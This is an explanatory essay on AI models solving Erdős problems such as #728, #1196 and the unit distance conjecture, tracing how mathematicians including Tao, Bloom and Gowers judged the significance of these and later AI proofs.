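Few mathematicians have defended #728 as an important result. Tao presented it as a use of existing methods, and Feng and colleagues were blunter about the AI solutions to Erdős problems as a group. They judged that none of the five new results from their own system, Aletheia, rose to the level of a research paper, and wrote that resolving an open Erdős problem "can be almost a triviality". They described many of the other AI solutions as "derivative". They were as hard on their own work as on their competitors', so rivalry with OpenAI does not explain the verdict.

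In 2015, Pomerance published estimates strong enough to solve #728. The judgement that the problem was easy therefore does not rest on hindsight alone, although solved problems do often look easy afterwards.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Bloom recalls that the early AI solutions to "much easier" problems led some people to assume that all of Erdős's problems were trivialities nobody had tried. On 16 April he responded with a list of ten Erdős problems that mathematicians had studied intensively, including the unit distance problem. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually, but not within a month.

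### Problem #1196

Three days before Bloom posted his list, Liam Price gave #1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro, a later model than the one that solved #728. He told Scientific American that he did not know what the problem was. The model produced a proof from his single prompt in about 80 minutes.

The problem concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another. Such a set is measured by the sum of 1/(a log a) over every number a in it. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured in 1966 that if all the numbers are at least x, the upper bound on this sum falls to 1 as x grows. Lichtman had lowered the bound to about 1.399. GPT-5.4 Pro's proof lowered it to 1 plus an error of order 1/log x.

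*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea using random chains of divisors. Each number in such a chain divides the next, so a primitive set can contain at most one number from the chain. If a random chain passes through each number n with probability close to 1/(n log n), the probabilities for the members of a primitive set add up to the average number of those members in the chain. That average is at most 1, so the sum of 1/(n log n) over the set cannot be much more than 1.

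The hard part is finding a chain with the right probabilities. Earlier work implicitly used one that always divides by the largest prime factor, which takes 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. This chain favours some numbers over others and leaves an unwanted factor of up to about 1.78 in the bound.

At each step, the new chain divides the current number n by a randomly chosen prime power. It chooses each power of a prime p that divides n with probability log p/log n. From 12, it moves to 6 or to 3 with a probability of about 28 per cent each, and to 4 with about 44 per cent. These add up to 100 per cent because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. When run in reverse, upwards from 1, the chain passes through each large n with almost exactly the required probability.

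The ingredients were old, but nobody seems to have combined them for this purpose since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. Tao told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". He suspected that the problem was easier than expected and that there had been "some kind of mental block".

The solution to #1196 differs from that of #728 in that specialists had tried the problem and failed, and the model used an approach they had overlooked. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the result "reasonably interesting", unlike the AI solutions to Erdős problems in the preceding months. Lichtman went further, calling it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's imaginary book of perfect proofs, according to Physics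 World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026).

Alexeev and colleagues also used the method to settle #1217, about long chains of divisors within a set, and a revised form of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin. It also gave a shorter proof of the theorem on primitive sets that Lichtman had proved in his doctoral thesis. Autonomous AI runs produced the first proofs for #1196 and #1217, while people supplied key ideas for some of the other results and wrote the final versions. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao notes that the AI proofs did not use quite the same framework as the paper.

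#### Luck or ability

Participants in the discussion under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196* wondered whether the model had just been lucky. One participant asked people to announce repeat runs in advance and report the results even if the runs failed, because people mainly reported their successes.

Arb Research, a research group, then supplied ten separate runs of GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem, in which the model was asked not to search the internet. Eight produced claimed proofs, and the other two only rated the conjecture as plausible. One run stopped after two minutes, and the others took between 38 and 67 minutes. Almost all of them used a random chain, although none prominently featured the one in the original solution. These figures come from a participant's quick reading, which did not check the proofs. Still, eight out of ten is hard to attribute to luck, and the model seems to have been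 able to solve this problem fairly reliably.

It is less clear how much of the success came from a better model. Bloom's site listed 1,179 problems in January, so #1196 had probably not been added when Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on the open problems in December. An earlier system might also have solved #1196 if someone had tried.

### The unit distance problem

No such doubt applies to the unit distance problem, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős eventually offered $500 for a solution. Points on a suitably scaled square grid give about n^(1 + c/log log n) such pairs, for some constant c. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would happen for every arrangement. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. The margin is tiny, about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in Alon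 and colleagues' explicit example, but any fixed margin disproves the conjecture.

The points of a square grid correspond to the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model generalized the grid by replacing these numbers with larger and larger number systems, chosen to contain very many numbers of absolute value 1, and then projecting the points onto the plane. Two points are one unit apart if their difference is one of these numbers.

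OpenAI says this was a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Bloom explains that people had missed the construction because finding it would have required a mathematician to spend a long time trying to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, persist with unusual number systems, and know enough of an advanced branch of algebra to make them work.

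When Gowers called the result a "milestone in AI mathematics", he meant that it was important. He said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, which is a judgement of the mathematics regardless of who or what produced it. He added that no previous AI-generated proof "has come close to that", which places the proof of #728 far below this result.

He still had reservations. He first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians might soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until one worked. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, he thinks a few hints would help a lot: look for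 a counterexample, generalize the standard construction, and let the number systems grow. By this measure, #728 would rank very low in difficulty, since the corrected question and a reference to Pomerance's 2015 paper might have been enough.

Litt writes in the same collection that the result discussed there was the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself, as opposed to as a leading indicator". By that standard, #728 could be a milestone only as a sign of later progress.

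### Whether #728 was a sign of this

AI soon solved harder and more important problems than #728, but that alone does not make #728 a good predictor. By Tao's account, purely AI solutions stopped appearing after about a month, so anyone who had taken #728 as the start of steady progress would have looked wrong for a while, then right from April onwards.

The later successes also required abilities that the solution to #728 had not demonstrated. For #728, GPT-5.2 Pro extended a known method in an area where mathematicians already used it. In #1196, the model found an approach that specialists had passed over, and the disproof of the unit distance conjecture applied deep results from a distant field. In January, it was reasonable to infer that AI would solve other obscure problems with standard tools. There was not yet evidence that it would find new methods, though that possibility could not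 be ruled out.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to a much harder problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The solution shows that the equations describing the motion of fluids can break down. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied a Lean proof along with a manuscript. It quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the events around the result, who called it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. De Toffoli and Duede reject the comparison. They accept that the Lean proof makes the result certain, but argue that a problem is not really solved until mathematicians have a proof they can understand and use.

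In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate computation. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November, also with the help of AI. There is now little room to doubt that AI can find such proofs, and the argument over understanding bears on what they are worth to mathematicians.

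### How Tao's view changed

In mid-January, Tao still credited the difficult research papers mainly to people. In February he spoke of "cheap wins". He became more impressed in April, when he said of problem #1196 that "we have discovered a new way to think about large numbers and their anatomy". Even then, he called the result a "nice achievement" and thought it was too early to judge its long-term significance.

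He helped develop the new method as a co-author of the May paper. His withdrawal from the Erdős problem community by August may not have been a judgment of AI. Noga Alon, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he no longer tries because of AI: "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore."

Tao's tone had changed by 8 September, the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement. He wrote that AI tools had "flattened the difficulty landscape" in many areas of mathematics. In January, one could at least guess that AI would do best on obscure problems with short solutions. Now he saw no clear boundary between problems AI could and could not solve, although he was sure that some were still beyond it. He blamed this partly on the speed of change and partly on AI companies not disclosing their negative results.

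He also worried that people were using up fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Promising problems had become scarcer than proofs, and even a rumour that someone was working on one could set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians might then stop sharing their ideas. This would also be a loss for AI research, because people had established what #728 meant and how new its solution was through open discussion on Bloom's site.

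Three days later, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) appeared, a declaration whose first 25 signatories had all won the Fields Medal. The signatories state that language models can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". They also argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using its problems as benchmarks, because the companies' goals differ from those of mathematicians.

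Tao's caution about #728 itself has held up well. The method did turn out to be close to an existing one, the problem was minor, and his complaint that companies keep quiet about failures was as apt in September as in January. His description of what AI could do was accurate in January but became outdated about four months later, when AI disproved the unit distance conjecture. He had seen a tradeoff between autonomy and difficulty, but in this case AI produced a difficult proof and people did the secondary work of simplifying and explaining it.

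Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, a set of lecture slides from October, says that AI can now solve many problems once thought difficult, increasingly often for users with no special expertise. But he adds that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved "even with massive computational expenditure". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis a month later settled one of the most famous of these, but does not contradict his claim about most frontier problems.
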